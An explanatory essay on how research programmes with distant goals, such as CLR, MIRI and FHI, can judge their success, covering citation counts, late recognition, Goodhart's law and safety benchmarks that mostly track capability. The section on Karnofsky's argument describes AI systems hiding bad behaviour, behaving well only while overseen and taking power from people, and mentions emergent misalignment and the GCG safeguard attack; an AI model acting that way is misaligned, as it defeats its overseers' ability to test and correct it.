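# How research programmes with long-term goals can define and measure their success

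## What makes success hard to see in research with a distant goal?

A *research programme* is a sustained effort by a group of researchers towards one goal. Most programmes find out within a few years whether they are making progress. A drug programme, for example, can run a trial to see whether its drug works. Some programmes in ethics and in AI safety (the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) have much more distant goals, such as preventing human extinction or catastrophic conflict between AI systems that nobody has built yet. Reaching such a goal may take decades, and even then it may be unclear whether the research made any difference.

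Success is easier to see in malaria control than in research with a distant goal, because health workers count malaria cases and deaths every year. Burkina Faso's malaria cases fell by 32 percent between 2024 and 2025, to about 7.3 million, and deaths fell from about 3,500 to just under 2,000, according to the charity Malaria Consortium in allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). People can argue about what caused the fall, but fewer cases and deaths are the goal itself. The UK government's guidance on evaluation, the *Magenta Book*, defines it as a "systematic assessment of the design, implementation and outcomes of an intervention". When the goal is distant, a reviewer can assess the design and implementation but not yet the outcomes.

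### Three organisations and a field

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, set out in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky saw that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and MIRI turned most of its research to that problem. Around 2020, it grew pessimistic about its own research directions and the field's, and it now mostly warns the public and policymakers and works on governance.

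The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a small research group that works to reduce s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on a vast scale. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR mainly researches how to reduce conflict and promote cooperation where powerful AI systems are involved.

Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a three-year project and lasted nineteen years. Its researchers worked on human extinction, AI and other large questions about the future, and it had about 40 staff at its peak. It closed on 16 April 2024 after the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts, according to the institute's closing statement.

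Researchers in machine ethics, a field that combines computer science and moral philosophy, try to design machines that can act ethically on their own. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) reviews 49 papers describing 48 such machines, found by searching eight databases and following up related work. Much of this research predates today's language models, and *Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) argues that the field's older criteria no longer fit because they assumed transparent programs that follow rules.

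### The basic terms, using CLR as the example

CLR studies, among other things, *safe Pareto improvements*. Two AI systems that bargain for different owners might fail to agree and carry out threats that hurt both sides. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how they bargain that leaves each side at least as well off as the original way of bargaining would have, whatever its outcome. For example, a failed negotiation might end in a small forfeit instead of a carried-out threat.

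A *research agenda* is a written list of the problems a programme intends to solve and its reasons for solving them. CLR's agenda includes working out when AI systems would fail to use these improvements by default, and what AI companies could do about it. An *output* is something the programme produces directly, such as papers, draft policies for the companies, and trained people. An *outcome* is a change in the world that the outputs help to cause, which in this case would be a real dispute between AI systems that ends without disaster. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results Based Management* (2002) defines outcomes more loosely, as the "likely or achieved" effects of outputs. Including "likely" effects is risky for research with a distant goal, because a programme could count effects it only hopes for as results.

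The *theory of change* is the stated chain of steps from outputs to goal. CLR's chain is roughly that researchers turn theory into concrete requests, AI companies adopt them, the companies' systems then bargain in the safer way, and this keeps some conflict from becoming catastrophic. Any of these steps can fail. The UK government's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* advises testing the most uncertain or risky assumptions first, and in CLR's case the adoption step looks like a good candidate. This step is called *uptake*, the use of a programme's ideas by people outside it. At the end of 2025 CLR was still drafting its requests to companies, but its other main line of work, on the unwanted "personas" that language models can take on, had already drawn follow-up research from OpenAI and Anthropic. That follow-up research counts as uptake, but it is not yet a reduction in suffering.

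A *proxy measure* is something observable now that stands in for an outcome nobody can observe yet. An example would be the number of AI companies with a policy on safe Pareto improvements. The *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. If the companies would have found the same idea by themselves a year later, CLR's effect is small, even if the idea prevents a catastrophe. *Field-building* is deliberate work to increase the number of researchers on a subject, improve their skills and connect them with each other. A small example is CLR's summer fellowship, which took four people in 2025 and supplied one new member of staff.

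### Four obstacles

**The result arrives late.** Malawi gave out insecticide-treated nets in 2024 and 2025. By June 2026 its malaria programme had reported about 1.8 million cases for the half-year, down from 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 (allAfrica, *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases*, 2026). If the nets had not worked, officials would have had a fair chance of noticing within a couple of years. FHI worked on a longer timescale. It held a workshop on whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain's workings on a computer) in 2007 and published a roadmap in 2008, and many of the original participants met again to take stock in 2023.

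Malaria control also has a distant goal, eradication, but each case it prevents is a benefit in itself, whereas an incomplete theory of bargaining between AI systems may protect nobody.

The goal itself can also change over such long periods. FHI's website described the institute's purpose in eight different ways between 2005 and 2020. Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, judges in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the goals stayed fairly clear throughout. That may be right, but the 2008 wording was about bringing "excellent scholarship" to big questions, and the 2017 wording was about ensuring "a long flourishing future". A good year of papers could meet the 2008 goal, but it's hard to see how anyone could tell within their career whether the 2017 goal had been met.

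**Prevented harms can't be counted directly, so they have to be estimated.** The World Health Organization's (WHO) *World Malaria Report 2025* estimates that more than 170 million malaria cases and more than 1 million deaths were averted worldwide in 2024. WHO compares the estimated toll with the toll it thinks would otherwise have occurred, and cautions that rising living standards and urbanisation probably account for some of the difference. Meanwhile, the estimated number of actual cases rose by about 9 million, to 282 million, so someone looking only at that total might have concluded that malaria control was failing. WHO can at least attempt to estimate averted cases because malaria occurs every year in many places, some with good protection and some without.

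No such comparison is possible for a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose the chance of one this century is 10 percent, and a programme would lower it to 9 percent if it works. An observer who initially thinks the programme is as likely to work as not then sees the century pass safely. The probability of a safe century was 0.91 if the programme works and 0.90 if it doesn't, so by Bayes' rule the observer's confidence that it works should rise only from 50 percent to 0.91/(0.91 + 0.90), or about 50.3 percent. Yet if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, lowering its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation.

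Harm done by the programme is also hard to see. CLR has looked into when efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them, and a safe century wouldn't show whether that had happened.

**The goal may be tested only once.** Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, wished in Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* that AI safety were more like car safety. Engineers crash test cars, drivers try the cars on quiet roads, and if a fault slips through, the usual price is a few accidents and a recall. Karnofsky gave four reasons why a good test result for an AI system could mislead:

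- The system may have learned to hide its bad behaviour, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping.
- It may behave well only while people have power over it, like King Lear's daughters before he gave them the kingdom.
- Present systems may be too weak to show the behaviour that matters, so that studying them is like studying human medicine on lab mice.
- Systems far beyond human ability may be as hard to prepare for as first contact with extraterrestrials.

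Karnofsky's lab-mice point is weaker now that researchers have at least some of the specimens he wanted. CLR contributed to research on "emergent misalignment", in which a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can become malicious much more widely. The King Lear point is that nobody can safely rehearse the moment at which an AI system could take power from people, and if it goes badly there may be no second attempt. Malaria control, by contrast, has been able to continue after failures more than once. When chloroquine stopped working, health services moved to artemisinin-based drugs. Resistance to those is now appearing in Africa, where WHO can track it country by country.

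The strength of the single-trial argument depends on how well the behaviour of weaker systems predicts that of stronger ones. If it predicts well, a programme gets many useful trials before the decisive one. MIRI expects human extinction by default if companies build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment. Karnofsky was sceptical of high confidence in either direction about such systems.

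Karnofsky wrote about whether an AI system is safe, which is a different question from whether a research programme has succeeded. A system could turn out safe because the problem was easier than people feared, or because a company's own engineers solved it, and in either case an outside programme would have made no difference. A programme could also solve every problem on its agenda and have developers ignore the answers. Karnofsky's four reasons show why a programme that aims for a safe system would find it hard to tell whether the system is safe. The programme would also have to work out whether its own research contributed to that safety.

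**Few people can judge research with a distant goal.** By contrast, anyone with a calculator can check malaria figures, even without knowing any medicine. The Burkina Faso report puts the fall in deaths among children under five at "almost 60 percent", from over 2,200 to around 1,300, but those two figures imply a fall of about 41 percent.

In machine ethics, experts can struggle to agree even on how to classify a piece of work. Tolmeijer and colleagues had two philosophers and a computer scientist sort each system by the ethical theory behind it. After several rounds they still couldn't agree on four papers, and labelled them "Ambiguous". They also sent their classifications to 45 of the systems' authors. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed changes or extra citations, most of them minor. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) also found no settled method for objectively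 validating whether a system behaves well. At CLR, even fewer people can judge the work, because the group keeps much of its strategic research private.

### Deciding before the outcome is known

Donors still have to decide whether to fund such research. CLR was asking them for $400,000 towards its 2026 budget, to hire researchers and keep twelve months of reserves. In *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), the group was more open about the odds and asked for the freedom to try unusual things that each have "a small chance of working out", without an exhaustive justification for each. That may well be the right way to run such a group, but it means that donors can't treat one failed project as evidence against it and need some other way to tell whether its projects are sensible long shots or bad ideas.

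Employers face the same problem and have less time to judge. FHI hired people on contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30 percent of them, so it had to judge researchers within that time on questions about humanity's long-term future. Sandberg left the verdict on FHI as a whole "to the future to evaluate properly". The university closed FHI without waiting for that verdict, though by Sandberg's account the trouble was much more about administration than about the research.

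When nobody can see the outcome of research, it is tempting for researchers to choose *legible* work, meaning work that outsiders can easily understand and judge. In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it would put most of that year's research effort into an "externally legible" agenda, partly to build a reputation in one area. In its first years, the Future of Humanity Institute had only three salaried researchers besides the director. Sandberg recalls that they felt strongly constrained to write papers that other academics would find legible, and that they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

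## Why are citations and paper counts poor measures for a small field?

For a programme run by a few dozen people, paper and citation counts may depend more on the size and habits of the surrounding field than on the quality of the work. Papers are outputs, and citations are a proxy for how much other researchers use them. Both counts are tempting measures when the outcome is decades away, because anyone can look them up in an afternoon. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, note that universities and funders increasingly use citations to decide on hiring, tenure and grants.

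### What a field's size does to its citations

Suppose a field publishes 50 papers a year, and each cites 20 other papers in the field. The field's papers therefore receive 50 × 20 = 1,000 citations a year from one another. If the field isn't growing, each year's 50 papers will eventually receive 1,000 of these citations, or 20 each on average. In a field with the same citation habits and 5,000 papers a year, each year's papers receive 100,000 citations, which is also 20 each, so the average doesn't depend on how many papers the field publishes.

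Growth changes the result, because the papers giving citations then outnumber the older papers receiving them. If references go to papers that are L years old, and the field grows by a fraction g each year, then

average citations per paper = r × (1 + g)^L + x

where r is the number of references per paper that stay inside the field and x is the number of citations an average paper gets from outsiders. The table assumes that L is three years.

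| Field | Papers a year | r | g | x | Average per paper | Total for one year's papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, steady | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Large, steady | 5,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100,000 |
| Small, borrows from other fields | 50 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 350 |
| Large, growing by 20 percent a year | 5,000 | 20 | 0.2 | 0 | 34.6 | 172,800 |

The study of bargaining between AI systems probably looks most like the third row. Its researchers borrow from game theory, economics and machine learning, so many of their references are to work in those fields, where few people cite them in return. The field's size does matter indirectly, because a new field has few papers of its own to cite.

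Total citations depend on the size of the field, so the large steady field collects a hundred times as many as the small steady one, even though the average per paper is the same. The citation counts of the most-cited papers also depend on size, because each later paper can cite an earlier one only once. If every paper in the small field cited the same classic for ten years, the classic would have 500 citations from inside the field. A paper in the large field would reach 500 over the same period if one in a hundred later papers cited it.

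A field with more papers is also more likely to produce one with an extremely high citation count. If the share of papers with more than c citations is proportional to 1/c², the most cited paper in a field with a hundred times as many papers should have about ten times as many citations.

Citation rates differ even between neighbouring fields. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024, and found that computer vision had the strongest citation impact of five subfields. A computer vision group would therefore probably collect more citations than a group working on bargaining theory, even if the two did equally good work.

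### Recognition that comes late

Citation counts also depend on when somebody checks them. The information scientist Eugene Garfield wrote about "delayed recognition" from 1970 onwards, and van Raan's *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004) gave papers that are recognised late their popular name. Van Raan searched a database of about 20 million articles for papers that "slept", with few citations, and later "woke", when citations rose. Papers in a deep sleep averaged at most one citation a year, and those in a lighter sleep averaged between one and two. Van Raan measured the strength of the awakening by yearly citations in the four years after the sleep. The chance of waking from a deep sleep fell steeply the longer it lasted, according to the summary of these results in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015).

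Thresholds like these are somewhat arbitrary, and Ke and colleagues found a way to do without them. Their "beauty coefficient", B, compares a paper's citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its peak year. The further its citations stay below the line, and the higher the peak, the larger B becomes:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = m

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, m is the peak year, and ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t/m is the height of the line in year t.

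If a paper receives 0, 0, 1, 0, 2 and 10 citations in years zero to five, a straight line from its first count to its peak runs through 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The gaps between the line and the actual counts are 0, 2, 3, 6, 6 and 0. Dividing each gap by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none) gives 0, 2, 3, 6, 3 and 0, which add up to a B of 14. A paper whose citations rose steadily along that line would have a B of zero.

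A reviewer at the end of year four would have counted 3 citations for the first paper and 20 for the second, but the counts were equal in year five. The coefficient would not have helped the reviewer predict this, because it identifies late successes only after they have succeeded. At the end of year four, the first paper's B was only 2.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22,379,244 papers across the natural and social sciences and, separately, for 384,649 physics papers. They found that B varied continuously, with no natural line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. One physics paper from 1951, with a B of 1,722, received few citations until 1994 and peaked in 2000. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on a paradox in quantum mechanics was also near the top of the physics list, so even a famous author's paper can be recognised late. Many sleeping beauties became highly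 influential more than 50 years after publication, and the top ones often did so in another discipline.

That is strong evidence against judging research by a few years of citations, but it doesn't show that late success is common. The vast majority of papers had low values of B, and the study left out papers that nobody had ever cited.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, examined whether unusual work is especially slow to be cited. They checked which pairs of journals appeared together in the reference lists of scientific articles from 2001. A pair counted as new if no earlier article had cited both journals, and it counted for more if the two were usually cited alongside very different sets of journals. They classed the articles with the top 1 percent of scores in their subject as "highly novel".

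Highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited over three years, but more likely to be in the top 1 percent over about fifteen years. Much of the additional attention came from other fields. Novel articles also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles). Their results varied more, so a funder who backed novel work would have had more failures as well as more highly cited articles.

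The measure captures only one kind of novelty. A philosopher who makes a new argument while citing the usual philosophy journals scores zero. Much AI safety research appears on websites and forums, where a study of journal articles would miss it. Still, a small programme that combines distant subjects should expect a slow start, and a funder who checks after three years will be checking at about the worst time.

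### Ideas that spread without their authors' names

Some ideas become so familiar that people stop citing their source. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Few people who use calculus cite Newton or Leibniz, and an economist can mention opportunity cost without citing anyone.

Citation counts are especially likely to miss the success of a programme that wants to change what companies do. Suppose an AI company adopted one of CLR's requests on safe Pareto improvements. An engineer might write it into an internal policy with no reference list, and later engineers might follow it without knowing where it came from. CLR would have achieved the uptake that its theory of change requires, but its citation count wouldn't rise. Inventors may also pick up an idea before academics do. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) checks whether patents cite neglected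 papers before other scientists rediscover them.

An idea can also come back under another name. *Forsaking your own* (2025) gives an example. Garfield had analysed citation histories to find papers that scientists had long ignored, but the subject returned to prominence only in 2004, after van Raan renamed such papers "Sleeping Beauties". Van Raan's later papers credit Garfield's pioneering work, but someone who searched only for the new name would miss more than thirty years of research.

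Outsiders who absorb a programme's idea without citing it look the same in a citation database as outsiders who reinvent the idea independently. The programme's counterfactual effect could be large in the first case and zero in the second. A programme that claims uncited influence therefore needs other evidence, such as an early draft that reached a company or an engineer who remembers where the idea came from. Without such evidence, it could excuse any citation count by saying that others had absorbed its ideas.

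### Neural networks, and the papers that never wake

Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, they seemed weaker on the standard tests than a rival method, support vector machines, and researchers shifted their attention to the rival. Better training methods, more data and graphics chips later made large neural networks practical, and they became the basis of modern AI. In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) consider the shift to support vector machines reasonable at the time but misleading in the long run. Machine translation had a similar history. Researchers had tried neural methods by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until around 2014.

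Lotfi and colleagues mainly criticise benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Citations can mislead in the same way, because researchers tend to cite what is useful to them now. In 2000, the value of neural networks depended on chips and data that didn't yet exist in sufficient quantity. Critics may well have been right about what the networks could do that year, even though they were wrong about the future.

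Another of their examples is a less convincing case of neglect. It is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks improve by competing. A reviewer thought the paper "may not yet be quite strong enough" for the conference, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

Neural networks could also prove their worth on a shared test. In 2012 a neural network achieved a breakthrough on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, and everyone in the field could see the scores. Whether a picture shows a cat doesn't depend on who is marking, but Lotfi and colleagues note that whether a system is aligned or safe depends on criteria that people first have to work out. So a neglected theory of alignment could be right and never have a comparable benchmark result to show it.

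Most people in a small, ignored field who think their work is a neglected breakthrough will be wrong, though it is an easy thing to believe. As an invented example, suppose that one paper in a thousand is a breakthrough, and that 20 percent of breakthroughs and 80 percent of other papers get few citations in their first ten years. Out of a million papers, 200 breakthroughs and 799,200 other papers will be neglected. A neglected paper then has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being a breakthrough, compared with 1 in 1,000 for papers in general. Neglect is evidence against a paper being a breakthrough whenever breakthroughs are less likely than other papers to be neglected. Van Raan's results are consistent with this, since he found that the longer a paper goes with almost no citations, the less likely it is to become widely cited later.

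Even a real awakening may prove little, because some late bursts of citations could be due to chance, as Burrell (2005) suggested in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who pick their references largely at random, and one simulated paper has the citation history of a discovery ahead of its time. Ke and colleagues tested chance explanations on their physics papers. When they reshuffled the citations at random, keeping the order in time, the highest B was only 30. A model in which highly cited papers attract more citations also fell well short of the real range. Chance probably explains many mild cases, but it doesn't seem to be enough to explain the extreme ones.

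### What happens when people count papers

Researchers who know that their papers and citations are being counted can raise the count. This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to track when people are rewarded for raising it. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) repeats a joke that university deans count papers instead of reading them, and complains that computer scientists were already cutting their work into the smallest publishable pieces before AI could help them write.

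Citations are easy to inflate in a small field, even without bad intent. In the earlier example of a small field that borrows from others, the average paper gets 7 citations. If authors cite four more of their colleagues' papers in each paper they write, perhaps out of politeness, the average rises by 57 percent, to 11, even though nobody outside the field has read any more of its work.

By late 2026, AI had made paper counts much harder to interpret. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gave 1,200 to 1,600 as a reasonable guess for 2027, and the conference's public list came to 1,665. Submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

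STOC's organisers worried about mediocre papers, but also about good ones whose authors couldn't explain them. AI tools, they wrote, had made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. They responded with rules that they describe as experiments:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
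- Authors must send a video explaining the work, which STOC's call for papers sets at 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, and authors must disclose any substantial use.

Submissions doubled even with the limit of five. Other venues have tightened their rules too. ICLR decided to limit submissions from groups in which nobody serves as a reviewer. The previous year, it had rejected a quarter of such papers without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. ICLR says many papers from these groups were excellent. Newcomers from a small field could easily be in such a group, so a limit meant to stop floods of weak papers might also keep out a few good outsiders. The preprint repository arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors who post unchecked AI-generated text (Maruccia, 2026).

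Many of the additional papers are real research. In August 2026 the computer scientist Uriel Feige observed that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable to papers at the major theory conferences, was becoming more common. He made this the starting point for a new submission system in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026). A long list of good papers might therefore be weak evidence of the skill of the people who signed them.

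A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. Departments would also test more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works, for example in a blackboard talk. Fortnow endorses the proposal but wonders why it took AI to make the field put quality over quantity.

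A research programme has somewhat different needs from a department that is hiring. If an AI system solves a problem on CLR's agenda, and the solution is correct and useful, it hardly matters that no human at CLR could have found it. The programme still needs somebody who understands the result well enough to explain it to a company and to notice where it doesn't apply. If papers come to take a tenth of the work to produce, a programme could publish ten times as many without getting any closer to its goal. The three-paper rule would suit programmes too. A funder could ask a programme for its three most important results and what each one changed.

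### What citations can still show

Citations do show that other authors found a paper worth mentioning, but who they were is often more useful to know than how many there were. Five citations from engineers at AI companies would show that the ideas in a paper on bargaining between AI systems had at least reached people who could use them. Fifty citations from the authors' former colleagues would be weaker evidence of that. Reading the citing passages also helps, since one author may build on a result while another lists it among twenty others in an introduction. A safety benchmark can also be cited often simply because other researchers need a standard test to run.

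A lack of citations can be informative too. If a programme plans to persuade academic economists and none has cited it after ten years, the plan probably isn't working, even allowing for the small chance that its work will be recognised later. If the plan is to brief three companies in private, a lack of citations tells us very little about whether it is working.

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which a group of editors and publishers drew up in 2012, asks funders and employers not to use journal impact factors to judge individual papers or scientists. It asks them to judge a paper by its content, and to consider other outputs, such as software and data, as well as influence on policy. DORA mainly objects to using a journal's impact factor as a measure of a paper's quality, and it doesn't rule out looking at the paper's own citations.

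The *Leiden Manifesto*, by Hicks, Wouters and colleagues (2015), sets out ten principles for using numbers to evaluate research. Two of them are that numbers should support expert judgement, not replace it, and that evaluators should allow for differences between fields. Evaluators usually do this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same age in the same field.

For a very small field, that correction depends heavily on where someone draws the field's boundary. A paper with 7 citations scores 1.0 against the small borrowing field in the table, where the average is 7. The same paper scores 0.2 if a database files it under a large and growing field, where the average is 34.6. Either choice might be defensible for a paper on bargaining between AI systems, which could be classed as philosophy, economics or computer science. The manifesto's warning against false precision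 applies here. Expert judgement would avoid the problem, provided the field has enough experts who didn't write the papers being judged.

The manifesto also recommends measuring a group's performance against its own mission. A university department may reasonably want its papers to influence other scholars, so citations are fairly close to its aim. CLR wants AI systems to avoid catastrophic conflict, and one company changing how its systems bargain would do more for that goal than a thousand citations.

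## Can publicity and wide adoption hide failure?

A company adopting a programme's idea is better evidence of success than a citation, but it doesn't show that the idea does any good. A project can have users, citations and funding and still have no effect on its goal, or a harmful one. Some people in AI safety call this *hidden failure*. To find it, a reviewer has to check separately whether other people use the work and whether their use of it brings the goal closer.

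A project's effect is roughly the number of adopters multiplied by the average effect of each adoption. Suppose twenty AI companies adopt a safety test that never catches a dangerous system. The effect is 20 × 0 = 0. If passing the test also leads two of them to release dangerous systems they would otherwise have held back, the effect is negative, and further adoption could make it worse.

A shop with a bad product usually loses its customers, but the users of a safety method may never find out that it doesn't work, because the danger it is meant for hasn't arrived yet. Publicity also has risks. Some people think it came too early for cryonics and nanotechnology, and that popular fields attract newcomers who choose easy problems.

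### Safety scores that follow general ability

Benchmarks are a good place to look for hidden failure, because anyone can check what the scores go up and down with. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is. Their title is their word for presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety. They worked in three steps:

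1. They collected scores for 26 chat models, and separately for 27 base models (which lack the extra training that makes a chatbot), on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put all the tests on the same scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that spread the models out most. This sum became each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models.
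3. They compared the models' order by capability score with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100 percent means the reverse order.

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from one more capability test. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 percent as low. These are some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark arranged so that a higher score means safer:

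| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Expert science questions, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attempts to get round safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
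| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had high correlations. Those benchmarks still have some value, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in at least one way. But TruthfulQA scores tended to rise when companies simply trained bigger models on more data, so a safety team that claimed rising scores as its achievement might be taking credit for improvements that would have happened anyway.

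A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also have a correlation of about zero. The strongly negative correlation for WMDP is unsurprising, because a model that knows more biology usually knows more dangerous biology too.

The Brier score is an example of a safety measure that can end up measuring ability. Researchers use it to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a lower score is better. Suppose one model assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer and gets 60 percent right. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, and its Brier score is 0.24. A second model assigns 100 percent confidence to every answer and gets 90 percent right. It is overconfident, but its score is better, at 0.10. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 percent correlation between accuracy and Brier scores, compared with 20.1 percent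 for a measure that covers only the match between confidence and accuracy.

The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two ways of training the same model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that people will stick to such careful uses. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, includes unambiguous questions as a comparison for its ambiguous ones. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on the unambiguous questions as a safety measure, although those results had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability.

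All of this can happen without dishonesty. People tend to count whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, and grant applicants have a reason to describe ordinary capability research in terms of safety.

*The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a summary that accompanied the paper, limits the paper's conclusions in two ways. The analysis leaves out tests of whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. The correlations can also change, as they did for TruthfulQA, whose scores seemed to depend less on scale among weaker models.

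### What later audits found

The models in the 2024 study are old now, but the pattern has partly held up. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks on the same subject, although the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

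BBQ, a bias test, did badly again because models' accuracy on it followed their scores on reasoning tests more closely than their scores on other bias tests. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say, but a model might answer "John" out of either bias or poor reasoning. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

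Tests of refusal (turning down harmful requests) and over-refusal (turning down harmless ones) were an exception. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, which wouldn't happen if both mainly reflected general ability.

Even a refusal score can be hard to interpret. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests on the public leaderboard HELM Safety. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues analysed 81 models' responses to it and found that no single tendency to refuse could explain the results. Three separate abilities explained them better, one each for handling direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. Two models with the same HarmBench score could therefore be safe in different ways. Three other datasets on the leaderboard were so easy that models passed 92 to 94 percent of the items on average,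 which makes it hard to distinguish the better models.

A model can also get a respectable score without showing any judgement at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and pick out the unsafe ones. Its main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A model that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record, and 52.7 percent of its alarms would be correct, so its F1 would be

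2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that.

Audits can also mislead when they cover few models. In an early comparison of seven models by Wang and colleagues, the models that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, there was almost no correlation (+0.02).

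The link between a score and real harm is probably the weakest of all. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent covered only known, predefined risks and 79 percent relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms.

One proposal is to multiply a model's failure rate by how often real users make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxicity. After the adjustment, the expected failures per 100,000 queries were about 1 for self-harm and 7 for hate or toxicity. The adjustment doesn't account for severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could do more damage than seven hateful ones.

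### Popular benchmarks and abandoned ones

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, looked for signs that researchers move towards better benchmarks over time. They studied 31 safety benchmarks from 2022 to 2024 and spent more than 220 hours trying to run the code. Only 39 percent of the benchmarks ran without changes. Citations had a correlation of 0.73 with the h-index of the most prominent author (a measure based on how many well-cited papers someone has written), but no significant correlation with standard measures of code quality. Benchmarks with code that ran did get more citations than those without available code, so users seem to care whether the code works, if not how well it is written.

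This is weaker evidence against popular benchmarks than it may seem. Prominent researchers may have better ideas, and tidy code has little to do with whether a benchmark measures safety. Broken code matters more, because two teams may repair the same benchmark in different ways and publish results that nobody can properly compare.

Many benchmarks also seem to get little attention after their release. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and puts only seven in its "Popular" tier. It lists 137 code repositories as stale but doesn't define "stale", and a finished benchmark may need few updates, so the number abandoned could be much lower.

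AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing models' safeguards, is at the other extreme. Solanke notes that its paper has more than 2,600 citations despite remaining a preprint, and sees this as a sign of how quickly the field builds on unreviewed work. But the same paper introduced the GCG attack in the table above, and many authors presumably cite it for that, so the citation count can't show how many people use AdvBench or whether the results changed what they did.

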